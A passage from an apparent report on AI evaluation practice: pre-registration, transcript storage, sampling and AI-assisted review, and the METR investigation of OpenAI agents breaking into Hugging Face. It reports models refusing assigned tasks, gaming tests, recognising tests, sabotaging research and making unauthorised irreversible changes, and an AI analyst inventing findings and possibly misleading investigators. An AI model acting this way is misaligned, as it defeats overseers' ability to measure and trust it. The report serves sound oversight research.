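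Transcripts have a related limit, since they contain only what a model writes and does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of test recognition in a model's internal representations on about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations whose users had opted in. In a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. The tests were different, so the 26% and 9% figures can't be compared precisely, but notes from reading transcripts will miss any recognition that the model does not express.

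A test can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and controls as much as on the model. Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing is still sound, because even a thorough record of a pre-release test cannot prevent something that happened months before.

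Even with closer access, an embedded assessor has to run a suitable test and record enough information for others to judge it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that outsiders produce useful results once companies give them access.

People can use even a suitable test to support the wrong claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning in general. Recording the settings answers only the second question. Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar mismatch in academic papers. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole, although each paper had tested particular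 models.

Forms that evaluators fill in afterwards can also make a questionable choice look careful. For example, an evaluator who calculated all three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but published only the 71 hours could truthfully write "excluded" under "treatment of cheating". The form would be complete, but readers would not know that the usual rule gave 11 hours. With a time-stamped plan, they could at least see whether the evaluator had chosen the exclusion before looking at the results.

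## What does pre-registration cost, and when is the cost paid?

Animal researchers who pre-register their studies, by time-stamping a plan before they see results, estimate that the work takes a median of 11 hours per study. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI evaluations. An outside evaluator can do most of the work before the testing window opens. An open-ended audit is harder to pre-register, because the team may have to use part of the window to check what it has found.

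### How UK AISI plans before the model arrives

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes UK AISI's method. The institute can finish its quickest automated tests in a few days, but only if everything is ready when access begins. Staff therefore write the experiment designs and a draft of the report in advance, then revise them after comments from research directors and outside advisers. The team starts setting up the model for testing once the institute has approved both documents.

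The approved plan explains how a model might cause harm and describes the tasks, the scoring and the analysis. It also sets out the form of the results, including the headline statements the team expects to make.

Before a team has access to the model, nobody knows which prompts and tools will bring out its abilities, so UK AISI fixes guidelines for elicitation in advance and chooses the exact prompts, set-up and settings later. A team could then adjust its prompts until they suit the test questions. To prevent this, UK AISI tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and measures the model on another.

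If the imaginary team from the sabotage test spent 30 of its 96 working hours writing, reviewing and revising a plan, it would lose almost a third of the window. It could lose another sixth waiting half a day for a director to reply. If the plan is already approved when the window opens, the team can spend the first morning checking that the model responds properly and tuning prompts.

Evaluators can also rehearse on other models. UK AISI periodically runs its tests on public models to get baselines for comparison, which presumably exposes broken tasks too. In 2024 it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be similar to the final model but available earlier. It had not yet determined how similar they needed to be.

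UK AISI puts "preregistration" in quotation marks, and the caution is fair because its post describes internal approval and mentions no public registry or independent time stamp. Planning early saves testing time and should make the tests better, but outsiders have to rely on UK AISI's account of which decisions came first.

### New plans and reused plans

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, is more demanding. It has three planning phases before the first registration and three more (data collection, data analysis and conclusions) before the second. Evaluators can register the plan publicly or privately, and can still change it between the two registrations. The protocol allows pilot tests and a first look at the data, after which evaluators may adjust the analysis if they document the changes.

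Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol may be counterproductive for evaluations with very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations whose methods are already settled. They say it is most valuable for audits, external reviews and high-stakes decisions. A three-day audit before a release falls under both the warning and the recommendation, because its timeline is very short and it informs a high-stakes decision.

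UK AISI plans ahead because testing time is short, while Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol, PREP-Eval, in that situation. If a team starts planning on the day it gets access, PREP-Eval's three planning phases would leave it little time for testing. The two positions are compatible if the team can reuse a plan it settled months earlier. Souly and colleagues, for example, ran their sabotage tests on four models, so much of the planning for the first could be reused for the others.

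Reusing a plan makes an evaluation more routine, and Carro and colleagues also think the protocol is unsuitable for routine evaluations. But a team with a settled method doesn't need to repeat all six phases. It can register a dated note that cites the old plan and lists what has changed, such as the model, the number of runs or the grader. The note might take half an hour, and it would still show that the team chose its scoring rule before seeing this model's results.

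An old plan can also be wrong for a new model. METR's usual rule for cheating was reasonable until GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the rule determined the result. Preparation also takes the same effort whether or not the auditor gets access. Any work UK AISI did specifically for Mythos 5.1 would have been of no use before release, because the institute didn't get the model in time. This is a good reason to keep plans general.

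Carro and colleagues defend the effort pre-registration takes by arguing that evaluators would have to do the same work later anyway. Planning can also show evaluators, before they run an expensive experiment, that it would produce too little data for the intended analysis. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol may take more resources than the alternatives because it requires documentation throughout, but they did not measure how much more. They demonstrated the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, none of which shows how long a team would need during a live evaluation.

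### Hours and pages in other fields

The best estimate of how long pre-registration takes comes from *A survey of researchers’ attitudes to preregistration in animal research* (Priboi, Mayer and colleagues, 2026). The respondents direct animal experiments in Switzerland, and most work in medical research. Only 42 of the 418 respondents had ever pre-registered a study. Their median estimate was 11 hours per study, with a range of 1 to 150 hours.

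Researchers who had never pre-registered a study expected more trouble than experienced researchers reported. Among those without experience, 71.4% named time as a barrier and 65.7% named low flexibility. Among those with experience, 40% had found time a problem, and 26.7% said pre-registration had limited their flexibility during analysis. Some of the difference may be self-selection, because researchers who expect pre-registration to be easy are more likely to try it.

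Psychologists also report that projects take longer with pre-registration. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked 299 researchers with experience of pre-registration to rate its effects from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Project duration averaged 3.07, meaning projects took longer, and work-related stress averaged 3.73, slightly worse than neutral. The researchers were much more positive about their analysis plans, which scored 6.01 for being better thought through, and 88% would recommend pre-registration to others in their field. The survey did not measure time in hours.

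Another psychology study, *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, found that 45.26% of experienced researchers had run into problems with effort and time. It argues that pre-registration should in theory only move the effort of writing the paper earlier, and UK AISI's early draft of the report relies on the same idea. But the researchers whom Sarafoglou and colleagues surveyed say that projects take longer overall with pre-registration, so some of the work is probably extra, such as planning for problems that never occur.

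In a set of economists' plans described by Development Impact, a World Bank blog, the median length was 11 single-spaced pages, and three plans ran to more than 90. Even so, only 25% explained how the researchers would handle missing data and dropouts, and only 8% covered outliers. An AI evaluation plan could similarly describe the tasks at length but omit how crashed runs will be handled. In a dispute, one page that covers crashed runs, refusals and the scoring rule would be more useful than 20 pages that leave them out.

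None of these figures applies directly to AI audits. An animal experiment may take months, so 11 hours is a small part of it. If the imaginary team wrote its plan during the testing window, 11 hours would be 11% of its time with the model, and 150 hours would be more than it has. UK AISI's version also includes a draft report and a round of review, so it probably takes longer than filling in a registry form. But AI evaluators can update a plan and reuse it for several models. If the first plan took 40 hours and each of three updates took five, the average would be just under 14 hours per model.

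Research from other fields hasn't settled whether the time spent on pre-registration is well spent. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, which compared different registration formats, says its data can't show whether the benefits of a detailed plan outweigh the effort of preparing it.

### Open-ended audits

In an open-ended alignment audit, testers follow up whatever looks suspicious, so a detailed plan may be out of date on the first day. Jessica Hullman's *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a study in which six PhD students tried a registration form for machine learning. One of them realised that his earlier work on language model behaviour would have been hard to pre-register because it was exploratory.

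Carro and colleagues give the usual reply, that a registered plan doesn't forbid anything and only shows which decisions came before the results. That answers the worry about freedom, but a team still needs something to write in the plan. It can decide quite a lot in advance, even for an open-ended audit. The entries below are examples for the imaginary team.

| Part of the plan | Fixed before access | Left open |
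|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model deceive users or exceed its instructions when it works as a research assistant? | Which scenarios to try |
| Stopping rule | Exploration ends after 60 working hours or at the end of the second day, whichever comes first | How to divide the hours between scenarios |
| Scoring | A definition of deception, a severity scale, and two readers for every flagged transcript | How to classify behaviour that nobody expected |
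| Reporting | Every confirmed case, the number of attempts, and the conditions under which the audit counts as inconclusive | How to explain the behaviour |

The stopping rule matters because a team can distort a rate by choosing when to stop. If the model sabotages research in 4 of 400 runs, the rate is 1%. A team that stopped at the first case, on run 20, would report 5%, and one that stopped a run earlier would report zero.

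Deciding in advance what counts as inconclusive is especially useful when models recognise tests. The team could write that it will not present good behaviour as reassuring if the model mentions being tested in more than, say, 10% of runs. Apollo reached a judgement of this kind about Claude Opus 4.6. With a registered threshold, readers would know that the evaluator hadn't picked the standard after seeing whether the results were good or bad for the developer. A threshold would not have given Apollo the new experiments it needed.

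The team can't know when it writes the plan which scenario will produce a finding, and exploration is most likely to mislead when the team picks that scenario afterward. Suppose the team tries 20 scenarios, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team reports only the most alarming scenario, the finding will look much stronger than it is. The team can correct for this by exploring for two days, writing down exactly what it thinks it has found, and testing that claim with new runs on the third day.

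The third day is the largest burden of pre-registration in an open-ended audit, and it takes away testing time. The team can lose less time by doing the new runs overnight or by having some people continue to explore. If the window is too short even for that, the team can still publish the finding and label it exploratory.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents access to a simulated company database and measured how often they made unauthorised changes that couldn't be undone. Khurdi used four models for development, then fixed the rules for judging each claim and tested three models that had never been used with the software. Results from these three could confirm or undermine the claims. In the plan, Khurdi classed tests of two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as exploratory before running them.

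The rules limited what Khurdi could claim. One claim concerned the chance that a single run would look clean when the model sometimes causes damage on that task. Khurdi had required at least eight cases from the new models to confirm it and found only five, so the paper reports the 57.5% result as underpowered rather than as confirmation. Another rule demoted a finding that Khurdi had initially favoured.

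Khurdi's results also show why a plan should specify the number of runs. On one task, Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem about 84% of the time. At that rate, a team would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage. The team can do this calculation before access begins and work out how many scenarios it has time to test properly.

A deviation log records whatever the plan did not anticipate. A long log is not necessarily a bad sign. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and recorded four launches that its researchers halted because of defects. Readers can't weigh 147 changes equally, so the paper discloses each change that affects a hypothesis where it discusses that hypothesis. A three-day audit would have far fewer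 changes. Recording 15 of them at two minutes each would take half an hour.

Audit teams could handle the prompts that UK AISI leaves open by adapting the two-part form that Hullman and her colleagues designed. Researchers describe the problem, the data and the measures of success in the first part before they train a model. They describe the final method in the second part after training but before they touch the test data. An audit team could similarly save its final prompts and settings with a new time stamp after elicitation ends and before the scored runs begin. The file exists anyway, so the extra step would take minutes.

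### Proving that the plan came first

Evaluators may not want to publish a plan in advance, since a developer could prepare the model for the test. They can instead publish a hash of the plan, known as a hash commitment, and prove later that the plan existed on that date. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

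For a small example, take a plan that consists of one digit. It says how the team will score the rewound conversations in the sabotage test: 1 means that only the last branch counts, 2 means that any branch counts, and 3 means the average. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the three possible plans have these fingerprints, each shortened from 64 characters:

| Plan | Fingerprint begins |
|---|---|
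| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

Before access, the team publishes the fingerprint that begins d4735e3a. After the tests, it reveals that the plan was "2", and anyone can check this by running SHA-256 on that digit. If the team had switched to the first rule after seeing the results, the new fingerprint would not match the published one.

The developer could easily guess a plan this short by computing all three fingerprints and comparing them with the team's. A real commitment would cover the whole plan plus a long random string, which the team keeps secret until it reveals the plan. Computing the fingerprint takes a fraction of a second, so almost all the time goes into writing the plan.

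The date of a pre-registration has to come from someone other than the evaluator. PRML, a project seeking donations on Manifund, puts nine fields (including the metric, the dataset and the pass threshold) into a file, hashes it, and gets a time stamp from an independent authority. Anyone can then check the receipt offline. The developer has an interest in promoting the tool but acknowledges that it shows only that the criterion came before the time stamp, not that the result is correct. PRML also has no standard way yet to link a commitment to evidence from the run that followed.

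A registration's time stamp is of little use without the date of the first results. Priboi and colleagues disclose that they registered their survey on 25 June 2024, during data collection, which ran from 29 May to 26 June. They may well have registered it before the analysis, but the word "preregistered" alone would lead most readers to think they had done so before collecting data. In an AI audit, the run log can supply the date of the first results if it covers every run.

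Hash commitments also don't reveal plans that the team never mentions. A dishonest team could commit to all three counting rules, publish the three fingerprints in different places, and later reveal only the plan that gave the best result, which would pass the check. The team could also register one plan, dislike the outcome, and never mention the plan. George Ofosu and Dan Posner, who studied early plans in political science and economics, make the related argument in EGAP's *Q&A with Members* that plans make research more credible only if the plans are precise and researchers engage with them in their papers.

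*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to verify discoveries by AI research agents that offers a partial solution. The method sets a total limit on false positives in advance and gives a share of it to every audit that starts, including those that nobody finishes. If a 5% limit were split equally over five audits, a team that abandoned four would still have to meet a 1% standard on the fifth. This requires someone to know how many audits started. For tests before a release, the developer can help, because it knows whom it gave access to and when. A system card could list every registered plan for the model, with a line on what became of each.

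### Registering a study before the model exists

An evaluator who already has a model can try out many set-ups and then "pre-register" the one that worked. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon, 2026) proposes registering the study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer can have tuned the study to that model before registering it.

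Their concern is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. They studied researchers who use language models to label data, which is different from auditing the models. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed that none were, and counted a false result whenever a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models chose the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day was correct about half the time, so the researchers counted a false result whenever a model chose it in at least 53% of pairs.

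The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model. When a combination produced a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team then followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced false results on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on Grok.

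Part of this protection probably comes from having a second, independent result. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results in the published data (24%) crossed the 53% line. Combinations that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time, so many of the original "successes" may have been luck. For the reviews, the carry-over rate was 26% against 12% overall, so some combinations did seem to mislead more than one model. The protocol would be less effective against a set-up that biases every model in the same direction.

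The main drawback of pre-registration is the wait for the next eligible model. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5 days.

Pre-registration would not make outside evaluators who test a model before release wait any longer than they already do. They can't have tuned their tests on a model they haven't received, so a plan dated before they got access is good evidence that they didn't fit the plan to the results. This argument is weaker for an evaluator who has already used an earlier checkpoint, and weakest for the developer, whose staff may have worked with the model for months. A developer's plan would have to predate the developer's first tests of the model, and outsiders rarely know when those took place.

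Thomas and colleagues also provide a template that fits the eight fields of AsPredicted, a free registration site. Researchers use it to record their hypothesis and analysis, the full prompts and settings, what counts as an invalid output, and the rate of invalid outputs at which they will drop a model. An evaluator could adapt most of the template for an alignment audit, but would have to replace the full prompts with rules for elicitation.

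### How many evaluators do it

Public records contain almost no sign of pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public information on 635 AI benchmarks into standard records. The field for a pre-registration link was filled in for 0.0% of them.

The 0.0% figure for pre-registration means that someone who looks up a benchmark in this collection will not find a registered plan to compare with the results. It doesn't show that nobody plans ahead. The only other field reported at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the information, so the zero for pre-registration may partly reflect a field left blank. The records also describe benchmarks, so a plan for auditing one particular model might not appear in them, and UK AISI's internally approved plans would not.

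A smaller count supports the same conclusion. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. By the developer's count, readers could work out the passing rule in three, and only one included an explicit number. The developer sells a remedy for this problem, but has published the method and a record for each document, so others can check the count.

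Official guidance is at an early stage. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published draft practices for testing language models. According to PRML's developer, the draft compares setting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers only automated benchmarks. These are the easiest evaluations to plan in advance because the questions and scoring exist before the model arrives. NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

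## What does it cost to keep and read every transcript?

Keeping every transcript from a short audit takes almost no staff time and probably costs less than a dollar a year in storage. Reading them all could take one person more than six weeks. Someone also has to check that no transcripts are missing, which is quick if the evaluator ran the tests and slow if the transcripts come from someone else.

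### What the testing software records

The UK AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source program it created for itself and other evaluators. The *Log Files* page of its documentation explains that Inspect logs every test by default. For the imaginary sabotage test, the log would contain the following.

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test details | The task, the model and the time the log began |
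| Plan | The steps of the test and the settings for generating text |
| Samples | The input, output, target and score of each of the 400 runs |
| Results | The combined scores |
| Usage | The number of tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) that the model read and wrote |
| Status | Whether the test started, succeeded or failed, with any error message |
| Updates | Later changes to the log's labels, with the author and reason |

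This record requires no note-taking during the test, but the team does have to choose some settings beforehand. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, so a team that wants all of them has to turn on an option. The log may also not show changes on the developer's side. If a developer replaces a checkpoint but keeps its name, the team has to find out and record the change itself.

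Logs of long agent conversations used to be very large because they stored every request to the model in full, and each request contains the whole conversation so far. If the software sends a conversation again after each of 100 messages, such a log holds 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the files better, which shrinks the logs of typical agent tests to about a tenth of their former size. Some logs still take up several gigabytes, but a reader who needs only the settings and overall scores can open the header alone.

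A log can even save time during the testing window. If a test of 400 runs crashes after 350, Inspect can reuse the finished runs and run only the remaining 50, as long as each run has a stable identifier. Inspect writes the second attempt to a new file, so the team keeps the record of the crash.

Logs are easy to alter, though. Inspect's functions for correcting a score preserve the original value and record who changed it and why, but anyone with the file can edit it without using those functions. A team that wants to rule this out can publish a hash of each log on the day of the test, as it would for a registered plan.

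### Checking that nothing is missing

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical method for working with logs. The group includes staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR. In their main example, they filtered out empty and incomplete runs, then checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of runs. A short script can do both in seconds, but someone then has to explain any gaps.

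Dropping incomplete runs can bias a result. Suppose 20 of the 400 sabotage runs crash because they exceed a length limit, and the model is most likely to misbehave in long runs. The remaining 380 would make the model look better than it is. A team that drops runs should report how many it dropped and read a few of them.

An evaluator who receives transcripts from a developer has a harder job, because nobody outside the company knows how many there should be. METR and Redwood Research had this problem at OpenAI in August 2026, and solving it took two extra visits.

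### Reading 400 transcripts

The costs of storing and reading transcripts depend mostly on their length. Here are some assumptions for the imaginary team:

- Each of the 400 runs produces 10,000 words, for a total of 4 million.
- A person reads 250 words a minute, so one transcript takes 40 minutes.
- Each run takes up 6 megabytes, about a hundred times the size of the plain text, and storage costs $0.03 per gigabyte per month.
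- An AI model charges $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, and it writes 500 tokens about each transcript.

| Job | Cost |
|---|---|
| Store all 400 logs | 7 cents a month |
| One person reads all 400 | 267 hours |
| One person reads 30 | 20 hours |
| One AI model reads all 400 once | $32 |
| Three AI models read all 400 once | $95 |

The team has 96 working hours per window, so reading everything would take nearly three windows. The assumed reading speed is also high for transcripts full of code and error messages. If the transcripts were five times as long, a person would need more than 1,300 hours to read them, while using one AI model to read them would still cost less than $140.

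The assumed length comes from UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person would need 4,260 hours to read them all, or about two years of full-time work.

UK AISI started by reading some failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, B4, kept refusing to do the work. It then used software to count messages across the full set of transcripts and to search a subset for particular phrases and behaviour. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". UK AISI couldn't tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried. Without this check,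 the model's low score might have looked like a lack of skill.

### Reading a random sample

A team that can't read every transcript can read a random sample and calculate the chance of missing a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen transcripts contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of missing it in 10 transcripts (7 hours) | In 30 transcripts (20 hours) | In 100 transcripts (67 hours) |
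|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Reading ten of B4's transcripts would almost certainly have revealed the refusals. But sampling is a poor way to find rare sabotage. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts, the team would have to read 299 of them, which would take about 200 hours.

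The formula treats *p* as the model's underlying rate. If the team only wants to know about the 400 runs it has, and exactly four of them contain sabotage, it needs fewer transcripts because it never reads the same one twice. Reading 211 transcripts would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one case, but that would take 141 hours, which is still longer than the window. Both calculations assume that the reader recognises the sabotage, which isn't certain after several hours of reading tool calls.

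A sample that turns up nothing is still useful if the team reports its size. After reading 30 transcripts without finding the behaviour, the team can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in less than about 10% of runs. UK AISI suggests that future reviews use a sampling procedure that gives such a limit.

Reviewers can often find problems faster by choosing transcripts deliberately. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts so that reviewers can get through more. The formula doesn't apply to transcripts chosen this way, so the team should record which ones it picked at random. With 20 hours available, it could spend ten on 15 random transcripts and ten on suspicious ones.

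### How accurate are AI reviewers?

AI review is cheap enough to cover every transcript. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI explains that it had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three AI models to look for cheating. It gave them a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted the cases where the average was at least 5. Staff can write most of the reference material for the models before the testing window opens.

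The reviewers are most accurate when the behaviour is easy to see. To find refusals, Dubois and colleagues built a scanner, an automatic check for one pattern in transcripts. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" had missed many refusals because models refused in different ways. An AI model given clear definitions chose the correct label out of four in 99% of 400 samples.

Accuracy drops when an AI reviewer has to judge intentions or follow a long series of actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested three AI models on 200 examples that people had also labelled, and found strong agreement on simple checks, such as whether the agent used too many resources. The models struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track all its actions across a long log. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic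 Benchmarks* (2026) also found large differences between models and between checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely tell good transcripts from bad ones when it looked for tool failures.

A second AI reviewer is of limited help because it can make the same mistakes as the first. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. When checked against human labels, mostly on difficult cases, each model was right on 19 of 25, and both were wrong in 5 of the 23 cases where they agreed. The overall error rate is probably lower, since these cases were harder than average.

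False alarms take up most of the human time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared AI models with human reviewers who had found faults in 25 of 50 test tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 tasks that the reviewers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

The problem is worse for rare behaviour. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), AI judges agreed with human labels in 88% of 240 comparisons, while two people agreed in 93% of 120. The judges found 86% of the positive cases, and 91% of their flags were correct. These figures imply about 111 correct flags, 11 false alarms and 18 misses, so the judges wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless items.

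If an AI reviewer with the same error rates read the imaginary team's 400 transcripts, it would probably find three or four of the four that contain sabotage, but it would also flag about 39 harmless ones. Only around 8% of its flags would be correct. The judges in the study may also have had an easier task, because they looked at prompts, reasoning and responses rather than long agent runs.

Reading all 43 flagged transcripts in full would take 29 hours, compared with 267 hours for the whole set. The team can save more time by making the AI reviewer cite the passage behind each flag, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. If a person can then check each flag in five minutes, the review would take less than four hours. Some flags will need longer, because a passage that looks like sabotage may be harmless in context.

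The team also has to find out how often its AI reviewer is wrong. Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner by labelling 25% of their dataset by hand, though they say nobody knows the right proportion. For the imaginary team, 25% would be 100 transcripts, or 67 hours of reading. It could do this before the window opens, using transcripts from older models. It would need to repeat the check if it switched AI reviewers, and it should still read some of the new model's unflagged transcripts to look for misses.

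Better tools may reduce reading time. UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, which can scan thousands of transcripts in parallel. In autumn 2026, UK AISI introduced Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Six days at OpenAI

The largest published example of this work is an investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six.

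The analysis drew on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens each, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for requests to an AI model. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment for the work.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
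|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80 at first, then about 280 | unknown |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a bit over 90% |

The $400,000 is about $300 per transcript, compared with 8 cents for one AI model to read one of the imaginary team's transcripts once. The difference is mostly because METR's transcripts were longer and were read more than once. If they averaged 3 million tokens, reading all of them once would cost about $20,000 at the price assumed earlier. METR searched the full set 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, which would bring the cost to about $234,000 before any follow-up work. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read them all once.

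Limits on processing speed mattered as much as money. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. With transcripts of the assumed length, 12 searches would take almost 20 hours at the first limit and about two hours at the last. An outside evaluator with an ordinary quota might not finish in a three-day window, even if someone else paid.

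The investigators spent much of the extra time on site getting and analysing a complete set of transcripts. During the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, and its own larger sample led to the estimate of 30%. OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, selected with a simple search that METR could check. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

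That test was possible only because the message board was a separate record. In an ordinary audit, an evaluator could compare the transcripts with the developer's billing records or a list of every run that started. Some of the records at OpenAI were also unreliable, so even a complete set could not have settled every question.

The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to METR, the model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make bad behaviour seem more innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately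 misleading.

Checking the AI agents' work took a lot of reading, because they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take one person 33 hours to read. On the final visit, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

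The costs do not carry over directly to an alignment audit. This investigation covered one very large incident, and most audits produce far less text. The $400,000 also leaves out wages. Three people worked on site for six days, a total of 18 working days, and spent more time writing and revising between visits. OpenAI's staff answered questions, collected data and reviewed drafts for redaction, but OpenAI has not published how many hours that took. The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the two sides agreed on the investigation.

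### Running the test again

A team that didn't keep its logs can try to repeat the test later, but this is easier with an old log, because Inspect can export the log's settings and use them for a new run.

Rerunning the tests costs far more than storing the transcripts. The conversation grows with each step, so the average request contains about half of the final transcript, or 6,700 tokens. If each of the 400 sabotage runs takes 50 requests to the tested model, the model would process about 133 million tokens of input, which would cost roughly $670 at the assumed price. The same money would pay for more than 700 years of storage. Developers often charge less for repeated text, but this estimate excludes the tested model's output and all the costs of the second model that plays the user.

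Tests with harder tasks can cost much more. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each of its 6,390 attempts. If every attempt had reached the limit, the total would have been about 16 billion tokens, or $80,000 at $5 per million.

New runs also can't replace the old record. AI models usually give different answers each time, so if a model sabotages 1% of its runs, about 5% of 300-run repeats would show no sabotage. Even if sabotage appeared again, the team could not use the new transcripts to check whether it had judged the original three cases correctly. A repeat is more useful for measuring how often something happens, or what changes when the team alters one setting.

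Sometimes nobody can repeat the test. An outside evaluator may lose access when the testing window closes, and the developer may change or withdraw the checkpoint. METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the investigators had to rely on existing transcripts and messages.

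## How many staff hours does the written report take?

Nobody seems to have published how many staff hours it takes to write the report on an AI evaluation once the team has read its transcripts. Going through a reporting standard item by item suggests about five hours for one test with good records. The total rises sharply when an item requires evidence the team doesn't have, because a single sentence can then take days of new testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a much broader document, came out 13 weeks after its assessment window opened.

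### Five standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each. Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders, so no single test has to meet all 28. If an AI model grades the test and there is no human baseline (a score from people who took the same test), 22 criteria apply.

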